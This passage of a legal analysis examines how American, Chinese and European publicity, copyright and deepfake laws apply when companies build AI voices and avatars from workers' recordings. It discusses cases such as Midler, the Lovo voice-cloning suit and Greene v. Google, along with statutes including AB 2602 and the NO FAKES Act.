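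Under Section 3344, if an employee's photograph or likeness is only incidental to an employer's advertisement or other publication, the court presumes that the employer did not knowingly use it without consent, though the employee can produce evidence to the contrary. This makes sense for an accountant who appears in the background of a brochure photo. An employer could hardly call a worker's face incidental to an avatar made mostly from it, but might try the argument for a composite to which 200 employees each contributed a small part. The rule does not mention voices.

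### From a singer's voice to a robot in a wig

The leading case on imitated voices is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988). Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much as possible like Midler's record. The agency had permission to use the song, but a federal appeals court ruled that Midler could still sue because California's judge-made law forbids sellers to deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice. She could not use section 3344, however, because the voice in the commercial was the backing singer's.

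Tom Waits, a singer who refused to do commercials, won a similar case against Frito-Lay in 1992 over a radio advertisement for Doritos. The jury awarded him $375,000 in compensation, including $200,000 for his distress, and $2 million in punitive damages.

In *White v. Samsung*, also in 1992, the same appeals court extended the right beyond voices and faces. Samsung had advertised video recorders with a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewelry beside a game board like the one on *Wheel of Fortune*. Nobody could have mistaken the robot for Vanna White, the show's hostess, but viewers knew whom Samsung meant. The court held that the robot was not White's "likeness" under section 3344, but that Samsung might still have used her identity under the judge-made right. Judge Alex Kozinski objected that celebrities could now stop other people from merely reminding the public of them. His objection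 holds for AI characters too, because such a broad right could give one performer a claim over every character with a similar manner.

In *Wendt v. Host International* (1997), George Wendt and John Ratzenberger, who had played Norm and Cliff on the television series *Cheers*, complained that two robots looked like them. Host used the robots, called Hank and Bob, as customers in its *Cheers*-themed airport bars. It had licensed the characters from Paramount, which owned the copyright in the series. The court held that the license did not eliminate the actors' rights in their own likenesses, and that a jury should decide whether the resemblance was close enough to violate those rights.

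*Wendt* helps a worker whose employer owns the footage and gives the character a new name. *White* is less helpful than it looks to a worker who objects only to the use of their gestures. Millions of Americans knew White's style of dress and her set from television, and Samsung copied both for its robot, but very few people would recognize a tutor's way of nodding.

### Whether protection depends on fame

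The rule in *Midler* covers only widely known voices. In Waits's case the court applied this requirement generously, rejecting the argument that he was not famous enough, but hardly any data workers would meet even that standard.

Other publicity laws have never required fame. New York passed a privacy statute in 1903, after a flour company printed a portrait of Abigail Roberson, an unknown teenager, on thousands of posters and the state's highest court ruled against her. The statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, forbids using a living person's name, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or trade without their written consent. In *Cohen v. Herbal Concepts* (1984), a woman and her small daughter used the statute to sue over an advertisement that showed them naked from behind. Neither face was visible, but the woman's husband recognized them in a magazine, and the court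 held that a jury could find them identifiable.

California's section 3344 does not mention fame. In *Fraley v. Facebook* (2011), a federal court let ordinary users sue under it over advertisements that showed their friends which products they had "liked". These endorsements might have mattered to the users' friends even if strangers would not have cared about them.

Fame still affects what a claim is worth. At the statutory minimum, 200 tutors would receive $150,000 between them, while a jury awarded Midler $400,000 for one commercial.

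An unknown worker in California whose voice a company has cloned can't rely on *Midler*, which protects only famous voices, and so needs the statute. But the statute covers a person's own voice, not an imitation. The worker could argue that a clone is more than an imitation because the company made it from their recordings, whereas the singer Ford hired in *Midler* sang the imitation herself. No California appeals court is known to have decided the point.

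### Two actors on Fiverr

The fullest American ruling on cloned voices comes from New York and concerns two people who were not famous. In October 2019, a client called "tomlsg" on Fiverr, a website for hiring freelancers, offered the voice actor Linnea Sage work recording test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked how the recordings would be used, he told her that they "will only be consumed internally, so will not require rights of any sort". She delivered them for $400.

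In May 2020 another anonymous client paid Paul Lehrman, also a voice actor, $1,200 to make recordings for what the client called academic research. Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that the client would not use the recordings for anything else.

According to the allegations summarized in Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025), both clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, and Tomlsg was Tom Lee, one of its founders. In July 2023 Lehrman and Sage listened to a podcast partly narrated by an artificial version of Lehrman's voice. Lovo was selling that voice under the name Kyle Snow and a clone of Sage's voice under the name Sally Coleman.

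When the actors' lawyer complained, Lovo called Snow and Coleman "fictitious characters" but confirmed that it had made them from the Fiverr recordings. It said it had permission and that sales were negligible. The claim about sales fits poorly with Lovo's marketing. Lehrman and Sage (2025) say in *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Sixth Cause of Action* that Snow was the software's default voice from 2021 to September 2023 and that Lovo promoted him as its fourth-best voice.

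### Which claims survived

The actors sued in May 2024, and Lovo asked the court to dismiss all their claims. J. Paul Oetken, a federal judge in Manhattan, ruled on that request on July 10, 2025. He had to assume that the actors' account was true, so they would still have to prove any claim he let proceed.

| Claim | Result | Oetken's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages plausibly limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
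| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | People recognized the voices, and Lovo used them in trade |
| New York consumer law | Survived | Lovo promised its customers commercial rights that it plausibly lacked |
| Copyright in Sage's original recording | Survived | Lovo played part of it in a presentation to investors |
| Copyright, for training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
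| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright does not prevent imitation of a voice |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The actors sold their voices as a service and had not shown that they worked mainly as a brand |
| Fraud and other common-law claims | Dismissed | They repeated the contract claim or overlapped with the Civil Rights Law |

Lovo's main argument against the Civil Rights Law claim was that New York had recently added a section on digital replicas of dead people, which implied that the law did not cover replicas of the living. Oetken rejected this because New York's courts had already accepted that a computer-generated image can be a living person's portrait, so the legislature did not need to say so. He saw no reason to treat voices differently.

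The invented names didn't help Lovo either. New York courts have often dismissed claims by people who merely share some traits with a fictional character. But Lehrman and Sage alleged that Lovo copied their voices "whole cloth" instead of borrowing a tone or a pitch. Oetken thought excusing Lovo because it had renamed the voices would create a massive loophole.

Oetken was also flexible about the filing deadline. New York allows only one year to sue, starting when the company first publishes the material, and Lovo had been using the clones since 2020. But a clone keeps producing new speech, and Oetken accepted that each new clip might restart the one-year period. Workers whose clones can be used indefinitely could badly need this rule, because they may not discover the clones for years.

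Levi, Feirman and Ghaemmaghami, in *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning*, highlight the contract ruling that chat messages can bind a company even if its staff use pseudonyms. Lehrman benefited from asking for his guarantee in writing. The xAI tutors had signed a form and had only a spoken assurance to counter it, and courts are often reluctant to let spoken assurances override signed documents.

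### What the ruling decided about training

Oetken did not decide whether a company may train a model on someone's voice without permission. He dismissed the actors' copyright claim over the training because they never explained what training was, "even at a very high level of generality", but he invited them to add the details. He also left open whether training might be fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

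The judge's copyright ruling on output was much firmer. A new recording can imitate an old one closely without infringing its copyright, as long as it doesn't copy the recorded sounds themselves. The actors' Civil Rights Law claim also depended on output, because it concerned Lovo's sale and promotion of two recognizable voices. Someone whose recordings had only helped Lovo's software speak more naturally would have had no recognizable voice like Kyle Snow's on which to base that claim.

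The actors filed a more detailed complaint three weeks later. They alleged that Lovo had turned their recordings into spectrograms, which are charts of how the energy at different frequencies changes over time, and copied the recordings hundreds of thousands of times or more while training a separate neural network for each voice. Lovo answered in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that a chart is not a sound, so making one cannot infringe the copyright in a sound recording. The actors compared the conversion to digitizing an analog tape, which does not remove the copyright.

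Lovo also argued that the training was fair use. It said that, by the actors' own account, they had never intended the recordings for AI or any commercial purpose, so training put the recordings to a new use. It also said there was no market for it to damage, because the actors had made the recordings only for Lovo's internal or academic use. In effect, Lovo was using the assurances the actors accused it of breaking to argue that it had not needed their permission.

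### Lovo's bankruptcy

Oetken planned to hear that motion on June 16, 2026, but on May 27 Lovo filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's property to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company and efforts to take its property, according to Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026). On May 28, Oetken stayed the case and adjourned all deadlines "pending further order", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy* (2026).

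Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). With liabilities that low, Lovo seems to have valued the actors' claims at little or nothing. Three years earlier, it had claimed more than two million customers.

Some of those customers could still be liable. Oetken observed that subscribers who used the cloned voices might have broken the Civil Rights Law themselves, and Lovo's automatic stay does not protect them. But the actors would have to find the customers and sue them in time, often over a single video. A judge has accepted the argument that a renamed clone is still the actor, but no jury has heard it, and Lehrman and Sage may never receive any money from it.

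### A dubbing artist's case in Beijing

A Chinese voice artist with a similar complaint did get a final judgment. Yin, whose full name the courts withheld, had made recordings for a media company that owned the copyright in them. The media company allowed a software company to use, copy and modify the recordings, including commercially. The software company made a text-to-speech voice from one of them and sold the voice through other firms. Yin found the voice in works on several popular apps, traced it to its source and sued five companies.

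In April 2024, the Beijing Internet Court rejected the defendants' argument, reported in Linklaters' *(Court) actions speak louder than words*, that listeners could tell the AI voice from the original. Under the court's test, as translated in National Law Review's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a synthetic voice is recognizable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can associate it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The court compared the voices and found them highly consistent.

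The media company's license did not protect the software company. Copyright in a recording does not include a right to let others make AI versions of the speaker's voice, so the media company could not give that permission. The Civil Code provisions in National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Designates Generative AI Case as Typical* (2025) support this conclusion, because they require a person who owns the rights in a picture of someone to get that person's consent to publish it, and they extend the code's rules on likeness to voices.

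The media company and the software company had to pay Yin 250,000 yuan, about $35,000 at the time. The software company and the company whose platform offered the voice had to apologize. The platform company and the two other firms owed no damages because the court found them not at fault. The Supreme People's Court has since designated the judgment a "typical case", which guides lower courts without strictly binding them.

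This test suits voice artists well, since colleagues and fans may know them by sound alone. It might not protect a tutor whose voice only friends and family would recognize. The tutors of Project Skippy would also find it harder than Yin did to dispute permission, because they licensed their likeness to xAI themselves.

### When copyright defeats a publicity claim

In the United States, a company with rights in a recording can sometimes use copyright law to defeat a performer's state-law claim. Federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", a state claim that concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to a copyright owner's.

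In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws sued Sony for misuse of her voice after it used a sample of her song "Very Special" in a Jennifer Lopez hit. Her record company had licensed the sample to Sony. A federal appeals court held that her complaint was really about the copying of a recording, and that she had no claim because she didn't own the copyright.

For AI voices, *Laws* is less at odds with Yin's case than it first appears. Sony used Laws's actual performance, whereas a voice clone produces a new one, as Midler's impersonator did. An employer that owns a worker's recordings may therefore be safer selling them than selling new speech in the worker's voice.

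### David Greene and the paid actor

David Greene hosted *Morning Edition*, the flagship news program of the American public radio network NPR, for nearly a decade. He never worked on Google's NotebookLM, an app that can turn a user's documents into a podcast with two synthetic hosts. Journalists and users told him that the male host sounded like him, and a reviewer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organization, noticed the resemblance independently. Greene's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a California court in January, relies on both section 3344 and the judge-made right.

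Google replied that the NotebookLM voice is based on a professional actor it paid, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*.

Greene's technical evidence comes from a voice recognition company he consulted. On a scale of −100% to 100%, the company gave a score of 53% to 60% for the claim that the host's voice came from Greene's, and it regards anything above 50% as relatively high. The comparison measures resemblance, and two people who have never met can sound alike, so the score doesn't establish the chief executive's conclusion that Google trained on Greene's voice. The company found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters, so a shared NPR style probably doesn't explain the score. But the complaint reports no comparison with the actor Google says it hired, which would be far more informative.

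Google could still be liable even if it is telling the truth about the actor. Ford's agency also paid a singer, and Midler could sue because the agency had told that singer to imitate her. Google's casting instructions could therefore matter more than the software's score. *Midler* would support Greene's claim if Google asked for someone who sounded like him. But if Google picked an actor with a pleasant radio voice who happened to sound like Greene, Greene should lose, since people are entitled to sell their own voices.

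The unnamed actor could also lose work if Greene wins, because clients may be wary of hiring someone who sounds like Greene, even though the actor has done nothing wrong. Oetken had a similar concern when he dismissed the trademark claims against Lovo. He feared that established voice actors could otherwise sue newcomers for having similar voices.

Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was about copying Greene's broadcasts and that copyright law therefore preempted it. Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* in July 2026. He found that Greene was complaining about NotebookLM's output, a voice that sounds like his, not the recordings that went into it. Google also argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic, but Breyer answered that the ruling concerned imitation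 in general. He sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Google had imitated Greene.

*Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October a state judge overruled Google's demurrer, a request to dismiss Greene's claims on the ground that they would fail even if the facts he alleged were true. Greene can now try to prove his case, but no court has found that Google used his voice.

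Breyer noted in his order that copyright law would preempt Greene's unfair competition claim if it rested on the copying itself. The same reasoning would probably apply to a publicity claim about training. Breyer acknowledged that Greene may still have copyright claims, but a tutor whose employer owns the footage can't sue for copyright infringement. If the tutor objects only to the training, copyright law could therefore block their publicity claim and leave them without a copyright claim either.

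### How four kinds of persona would fare

The table assumes that the worker is not famous and has not validly licensed the use. It gives likely outcomes because courts have ruled on few of these situations.

| Persona | California or New York | China |
|---|---|---|
| Direct clone, presented as the worker | Strong claim | Strong claim |
| Clone with a new name | Strong in New York if people recognize it, less certain in California for a voice | Strong if the public or people in the field recognize it |
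| Composite voice | Weak, unless listeners still hear one particular person | Weak, for the same reason |
| Cartoon with the worker's gestures | Very weak | Weak for likeness, better for personal information |

A direct clone is the simplest case. The band No Doubt licensed avatars of its members for a video game, but players could make the avatars perform other artists' songs. In 2011 a California appeals court let the band's claim proceed, rejecting the publisher's free speech defense because the avatars were literal copies of the musicians doing what they were famous for.

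The makers of Hank, Bob and Kyle Snow found that changing a persona's name makes little difference if people still recognize the face or voice. In California, a worker whose face is cloned is better protected than one whose voice is cloned, because section 3344 covers a likeness without requiring that the worker be famous or that an original photograph be used.

American law offers very little guidance on composites. Lehrman and Sage alleged that their clones were not composites, so Oetken did not have to consider one. But his reasoning depends on whether people can recognize the plaintiff, not on how much each person contributed. Ada, who could hear herself in the hypothetical three-way blend, would have a reasonable claim. Ben and Cleo contributed as much as she did, but they probably would not have a claim if nobody could hear them.

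A software match would be useful evidence for Ada, but she would also want testimony from listeners who recognized her. A woman whom the company had never recorded would have to show that it set out to imitate her, not just that she sounded like the composite.

Some musicians are trying to extend the law to AI systems that learn from many people. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes a proposed class action in which Isbell and others accuse Suno, an AI music generator, of extracting musicians' identifying attributes. If a court accepts that taking these attributes is enough for liability, even when no single musician is recognizable in the output, data workers could make the same argument about a persona built from many workers' faces and voices.

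New York's highest court declined to go that far for images. In *Lohan v. Take-Two* (2018), the actor Lindsay Lohan sued over a blonde video game character who shared her style and some of her poses. The court accepted that a computer-generated figure can be someone's portrait but found this one too generic to be hers. By the same reasoning, a tutor is unlikely to succeed in a claim over a cartoon with their smile.

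A company could also argue that the cartoon is an original creative work. In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter sued over two half-human, half-worm comic book villains named Johnny and Edgar Autumn. Readers could easily see the reference, but California's Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the comics because the artists had added enough of their own. Ani looks and behaves so differently from any tutor that xAI would have a strong defense on this ground, even if someone recognized one of the tutor's gestures.

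Chinese law may protect some workers whom American publicity law does not. National Law Review's article on the Beijing cases describes a video blogger named Liao who sued a company that had turned his videos into face-swapping templates. The templates kept his movements, clothes and lighting but showed someone else's face. The Beijing Internet Court held that this did not violate his rights in his likeness, because viewers would identify a different person. But it ordered the company to apologize and compensate him for emotional distress because it had processed his facial information without consent to make the swap. The court added that highly recognizable movements can form part of a person's likeness. Under this approach, a worker whose gestures animate a cartoon could complain about how the company made it, even if nobody could identify the worker on screen.

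### The gap for unrecognizable personas

In most of the United States, publicity law protects workers only if people can recognize them in the persona. Companies therefore have good reason to blend voices until no contributor is recognizable. Blending protects workers from impersonation, but it also lets a company use their voices to build something they would have refused to take part in, such as an AI companion that acts jealous, without owing them anything under publicity law.

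There is a reasonable case for leaving this gap open. Actors and animators constantly borrow a friend's laugh or a stranger's walk, and a right in every mannerism would make much of their work unlawful. A character that resembles no recognizable person also harms no one's reputation. But xAI asked its tutors to sign a form and sit in front of a camera, which an animator borrowing a stranger's walk does not do, and the tutors' complaint about Ani doesn't depend on anyone recognizing them.

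When nobody would recognize a worker in a synthetic persona, a contract can protect the worker better than publicity law, because the company can still break a promise about how it will use the recordings. The voice actors Lehrman and Sage had a contract claim against Lovo that did not depend on whether its synthetic voices, Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman, sounded like them. If Lovo had used the recordings only to improve a composite voice, the actors would probably have had no Civil Rights Law claim, but they could still have sued over the promise that the recordings were for research and tests.

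## What deepfake and digital replica laws add

Lawmakers in the United States and Europe have passed new laws on deepfakes, which are synthetic images or recordings that appear to show a real person. The lawmakers mostly had singers, film actors and victims of fake pornography in mind, so the laws help data workers only where the workers' situation is similar. The laws cover sexual images, contracts that permit a digital replica, the release of a replica without permission, and the labeling of AI-generated content for audiences. A company that published a sexually explicit replica of a worker could break several of these laws, but xAI probably breaks none with a cartoon character like Ani.

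### Sexual images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime, in certain circumstances, to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without their consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the crime includes publishing a "digital forgery", an intimate image created or altered with AI or other technology. If the forgery shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it.

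The federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization" free from "force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation, or coercion". This is a much higher standard than BIPA's, which accepts a release that an employee had to sign to keep the job.

If an employer required its staff to sign a release like xAI's and later published an explicit video that seemed to show one of them, the release would probably not count as consent. The simplest reason is that permission to use someone's likeness in "commercial products" is very different from permission to publish a sexual image of them.

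A release is harder to judge when it mentions explicit material and signing it is a condition of the job. The employer would argue that it was free to dismiss staff anyway, and courts seldom find duress in a threat to do something lawful. The worker could answer that Congress listed coercion as well as duress, so it presumably meant to cover more. Under Wertheimer's test, the demand would also be coercive for an existing employee with no reasonable alternative. The worker's reading fits the statute's wording better, but courts tend to resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favor of the accused. No court is known to have decided the point.

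A false assurance could also invalidate consent. If a manager told staff that their faces would never appear in a product while already planning to use them in one, that would be misrepresentation. Misrepresentation would be harder to prove if the company had changed its plans later.

The act covers only visual forgeries that show nudity or sexual conduct and look so real that a reasonable person couldn't tell them from genuine images. This excludes any cartoon, and may exclude a realistic double who flirts in lingerie. The act also doesn't protect a voice artist whose cloned voice describes sex in detail.

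Workers can't sue under the act, because only federal prosecutors can bring charges. They can ask a platform to remove an image, and NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that the platform then has 48 hours to do so and to make a reasonable effort to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which has applied since May 2026. Critics fear that people will use false complaints to suppress lawful speech.

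### Who can sue over a sexual deepfake

A 2022 federal law already lets people sue over genuine intimate images that someone shared without their consent. Under that law, consenting to the creation of an image doesn't establish consent to sharing it. The same rule would be useful for data workers, who often agree to be filmed without knowing where the footage will end up.

The DEFIANCE Act would extend the right to sue to cover sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it without objection in January 2026. It had passed an earlier version the same way in 2024, but the House never voted on that one. No House vote on the new version has been reported, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

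California already allows people to sue over deepfake pornography that depicts them, and it sets unusually demanding terms for consent. The person must knowingly and voluntarily sign an agreement in plain language that gives a general description of the sexual material and of the work it will appear in. They can then cancel within three business days, unless they had at least 72 hours to read the agreement or their representative approved it in writing. xAI's form, as reported, would not meet these terms, but they apply only to pornography.

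From December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act bans "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Regulators enforce the Act, so a worker who finds such an app can complain, but the ban doesn't give the worker a right to sue for damages. A separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize publishing realistic sexual fakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

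### California's limits on replica clauses

The laws on contracts are closer to the tutors' problem because they deal with people who signed something. California's AB 2602 came out of the 2023 strike by SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024) reports that studios had proposed asking performers to consent to replicas at "initial employment". The union feared that studios would scan its members and use their faces, voices and movements elsewhere without extra pay.

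The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, took effect on January 1, 2025. A clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if all of the following are true:

- It allows the creation and use of a digital replica of the person's voice or likeness in place of work the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It doesn't include a reasonably specific description of the replica's intended uses.
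- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights nor a union whose collective agreement expressly addresses replicas.

A lawyer's involvement counts only if the commercial terms also appear clearly in a document that the person signed or initialed.

AB 2602 makes a clause unenforceable only if it is too vague and the person signed it without representation. A vague clause is therefore enforceable if a suitable lawyer negotiated it, and a specific clause is enforceable even if the person had no help. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, incorrectly describes AB 2602 as covering clauses that are too vague "or" that people signed without representation.

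A company may still enforce a vague clause if its use of the replica is consistent with the rest of the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original photography or soundtrack. For example, a studio could probably use a replica to repair a line of dialogue in the film an actor was hired for, even if the contract doesn't mention that use.

### Why "in place of work" may exclude data workers

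The tutors' situation fits two of the conditions well. "Commercial products" isn't a reasonably specific description, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that a lawyer or union negotiated the release. xAI could hardly rely on the exception if it used a chat about morning showers to create a sexual companion.

The obstacle is AB 2602's condition about replacing work. The law protects an actor whose digital double takes a role the actor would otherwise have played. xAI hired the tutors to label, rate and record, and was never going to employ them to talk to Grok's users, so a talking avatar built from their footage would not replace work they would otherwise have done. On that reading, the law doesn't apply to the release, however vague it is.

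A tutor's one decent answer is that the legal test is what the clause allows, not what the company mainly wants it for. A release that permits any commercial use would let xAI clone a tutor's voice and generate more training speech with it, instead of paying the tutor to record another session. Recording that session is plainly work the tutor would otherwise have done in person. The argument gets weaker once the job has ended, because a laid-off tutor has no further sessions to lose.

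These laws fit other workers more easily. A bank teller whose digital replica answers customers' questions has a good case, as does a voice artist whose cloned voice reads the next audiobook in a series.

Even a tutor who met this condition would have to show that a digital replica was involved. The law defines a replica as a "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as the individual, which excludes Ani and most composites. xAI could also argue that its form didn't permit a replica, because it promised not to create a "digital version" of anyone. That argument would defeat the claim under AB 2602, but it would also commit xAI to its promise, which is more useful to the tutors than the claim.

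If a worker meets every condition, the clause becomes unenforceable, but only for new performances by the replica recorded on or after January 1, 2025. This can help people who signed years earlier. The rest of the contract stays in force, including any permission to train on the recordings. Because the company loses its permission for those new performances, the worker can bring a publicity claim that the release would otherwise have blocked, though the law doesn't award damages by itself.

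Employers of Californians can't easily avoid the law by choosing another state's law instead. The Judiciary Committee's analysis cites an existing rule that stops employers from making people who mainly live and work in California give up the state's legal protections, unless the employee's own lawyer agreed to it.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have similar laws. Illinois passed its Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act in August 2024, and New York's rule, in its General Obligations Law, has applied since January 2025. Both target clauses that let a replica replace in-person work, describe the replica's uses too vaguely, and bind someone who had no lawyer or union. A tutor would face the same obstacle in all three states. Illinois has also amended its right of publicity law to cover unauthorized digital replicas, but this won't have helped anyone in Project Skippy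 because xAI didn't hire tutors there.

New York's Fashion Workers Act is a better template, though it covers hardly any data workers. Since June 2025, it has required a model's separate written consent to a digital replica, and the client must set out the scope, purpose, rate of pay and duration. The model doesn't have to show that the replica is taking away a particular job, and a company can't get the permission through a general release. There is no obvious reason to give these protections to people who pose for clothing catalogs but not to people who record facial expressions for avatars.

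### A clearer claim for cloned voices in California

Section 3344 left it unclear whether an unknown Californian could sue over a cloned voice. SB 1111, which became law on September 30, 2026, addresses this by clarifying that "voice" and "likeness" in section 3344 include a digital replica (CalMatters, *SB 1111*, 2026). It should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws passed this year.

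SB 1111 also removes a presumption that favored employers when an employee's likeness was only incidental to an advertisement. The Assembly committee called the presumption, which dates from 1971, outdated because photographs are now easy to edit. An employer that puts a worker's digital double in the background of a commercial will no longer be able to rely on that presumption in its defense.

The new law omits the consumer warning requirement that led the governor to veto a similar bill in 2025. Neither the new law nor section 3344 defines valid consent. A company can still rely on a signed release unless AB 2602 or ordinary contract law prevents it.

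### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, was the first state law to respond mainly to AI imitations of singers. It added voices, expressly including simulated ones, to an older law on names and likenesses, and it protects everyone, famous or not. People can sue anyone who makes their voice or likeness available to the public knowing it was unauthorized. They can also sue over a tool whose main purpose is to produce particular people's voices or likenesses without authorization.

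Tennessee's ELVIS Act does much less for a person who has signed a release. The state treats rights in a person's voice and likeness as property that the owner may freely license or assign, and the act doesn't limit how long a license can last or require it to describe the uses. Because assigning a right transfers it completely, a worker could in principle sign away the right to sue over their own voice. Record companies, which were among the act's main supporters, can also enforce it on behalf of artists with whom they have exclusive contracts.

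### What the NO FAKES Act would change

The NO FAKES Act, still a bill, would create a national right to authorize digital replicas of one's voice or likeness. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (*Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*, 2026). On September 30, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, alone blocked Blackburn's bill on the Senate floor (Raw Story, *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor*, 2026). Like the DEFIANCE Act, it will have to start again if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

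The committee's version, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), is the only American text discussed here that would cap the length of a license for any adult. A license from a living person would be valid only "to the extent that" it lasts no more than ten years, so a perpetual license would most likely be cut to ten years rather than voided. A license would also need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. The committee deleted wording that let a representative sign for a living adult, so an agent or staffing company could not sign for a worker.

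Unlike AB 2602, the bill doesn't depend on whether the replica replaces anyone's work. It would cover a tutor whose recognizable replica was used to sell insurance, even if the tutor had never sold any.

The minimum damages are also larger. A company that isn't an online service would owe at least $25,000 for each work containing an unauthorized replica, compared with $750 under California's section 3344. For four advertisements, it would owe at least $100,000. A worker who won would recover legal fees, and one who lost would have to pay the company's fees only if they had sued in bad faith. Workers would have three years to sue from when they discovered the replica or should have discovered it.

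But the bill has several gaps that matter to data workers.

A company is liable only if it knows that nobody authorized the replica, or deliberately avoids finding out. An employer with a defective release might say that it honestly believed the release was valid. It could also escape liability by removing the replica as soon as practical after learning of the problem, which might leave the worker with no money.

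After a license ends, which it must within ten years, the company may keep using a replica in existing recordings, videos and transmissions in ways the license allowed. This makes sense for a finished film. For a character who talks to customers every day, the company might argue that the character is itself the replica and can keep talking. The worker would answer that each new conversation is a new performance, which needs a current license. The worker's reading is more natural, because the bill defines a replica as something "newly created" and contained in a particular work or transmission, but it would be better to say so expressly.

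The limits don't apply to a license under a collective bargaining agreement that addresses replicas. The bill also wouldn't impose liability for conduct covered by a contract signed before its enactment. The Project Skippy tutors signed their release in 2025, so a replica that it validly permitted would remain lawful for as long as the release lasts.

The bill excuses a company if a persona's resemblance to someone is "purely coincidental" and that person either isn't publicly known or has a voice or likeness without commercial value. A disclaimer isn't evidence of coincidence. A worker whose recordings trained the persona can argue that the resemblance isn't coincidental, but a stranger who happens to sound like a composite persona would usually have no claim.

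### Rothman's objection to licensable likenesses

Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania and the best-known critic of this approach, has argued that a new right over digital replicas can leave people with less control of their identities if companies can acquire it from them. A studio, record label or employer with little use for an uncertain state-law claim may want a clear national right, and can ask for it in every standard contract.

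Her worry is based on agreements people already sign. The Assembly committee quotes her 2018 book, which describes how people trying to break into music, acting or modeling often sign away their publicity rights on "predatory" terms, sometimes forever, to get work or representation. She also describes college athletes, whose sports association claimed perpetual rights to their names and likenesses as a condition of playing. The xAI tutors signed a similar form for an hourly wage.

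*Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), from the Office of Representative María Elvira Salazar, presents the bill as "safeguarding individuals' control". Under the bill, a living person could not assign their digital replica right, and the committee added that creditors and bankruptcy courts could not take it. A license would have to be signed, limited in time and reasonably specific. Companies can already obtain perpetual licenses in most of the country, so these limits would be an improvement for anyone a company wants to copy openly.

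Part of Rothman's argument still holds. Ten years is a very long time for someone in a six-month job, and the bill doesn't stop a company from asking for another ten. It also doesn't prohibit employers from making a license a condition of work. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, it doesn't require that consent be free of coercion.

Its definition of a "right holder" also includes companies that acquire, through a license, the right to authorize replicas. A worker who gave an employer an exclusive license might need the employer's permission to release their own digital double, and the employer could arguably sue a worker who released one without it. Rothman's objection applies even more strongly to the ELVIS Act, which allows a complete transfer and has no time limit.

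A better bill would keep the ten-year limit for people who negotiate their licenses and set a much shorter one for licenses that an employer requires. The NO FAKES Act would already protect children more strictly by limiting their licenses to five years, ending them at 18 and requiring a court's approval. Adults don't need a court to approve their contracts, but an adult who will lose their job by refusing has limited choice, as does a child whose parent signs.

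### Denmark's proposal

Denmark has proposed adding protection for ordinary people to its copyright law. The government's 2025 draft would require a person's consent before anyone shares a realistic digital imitation of their physical characteristics, such as their face or voice, with exceptions for satire and parody. The protection would last until 50 years after the person's death. A separate rule would protect artists' performances.

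The proposal would apply regardless of fame or commercial use, which makes it simpler for an unknown worker than most American publicity law. But it too covers only realistic imitations, so it wouldn't cover a cartoon. The government wanted the law to take effect on March 31, 2026, but it is unclear whether parliament has adopted it in that form.

### Labels for synthetic performers

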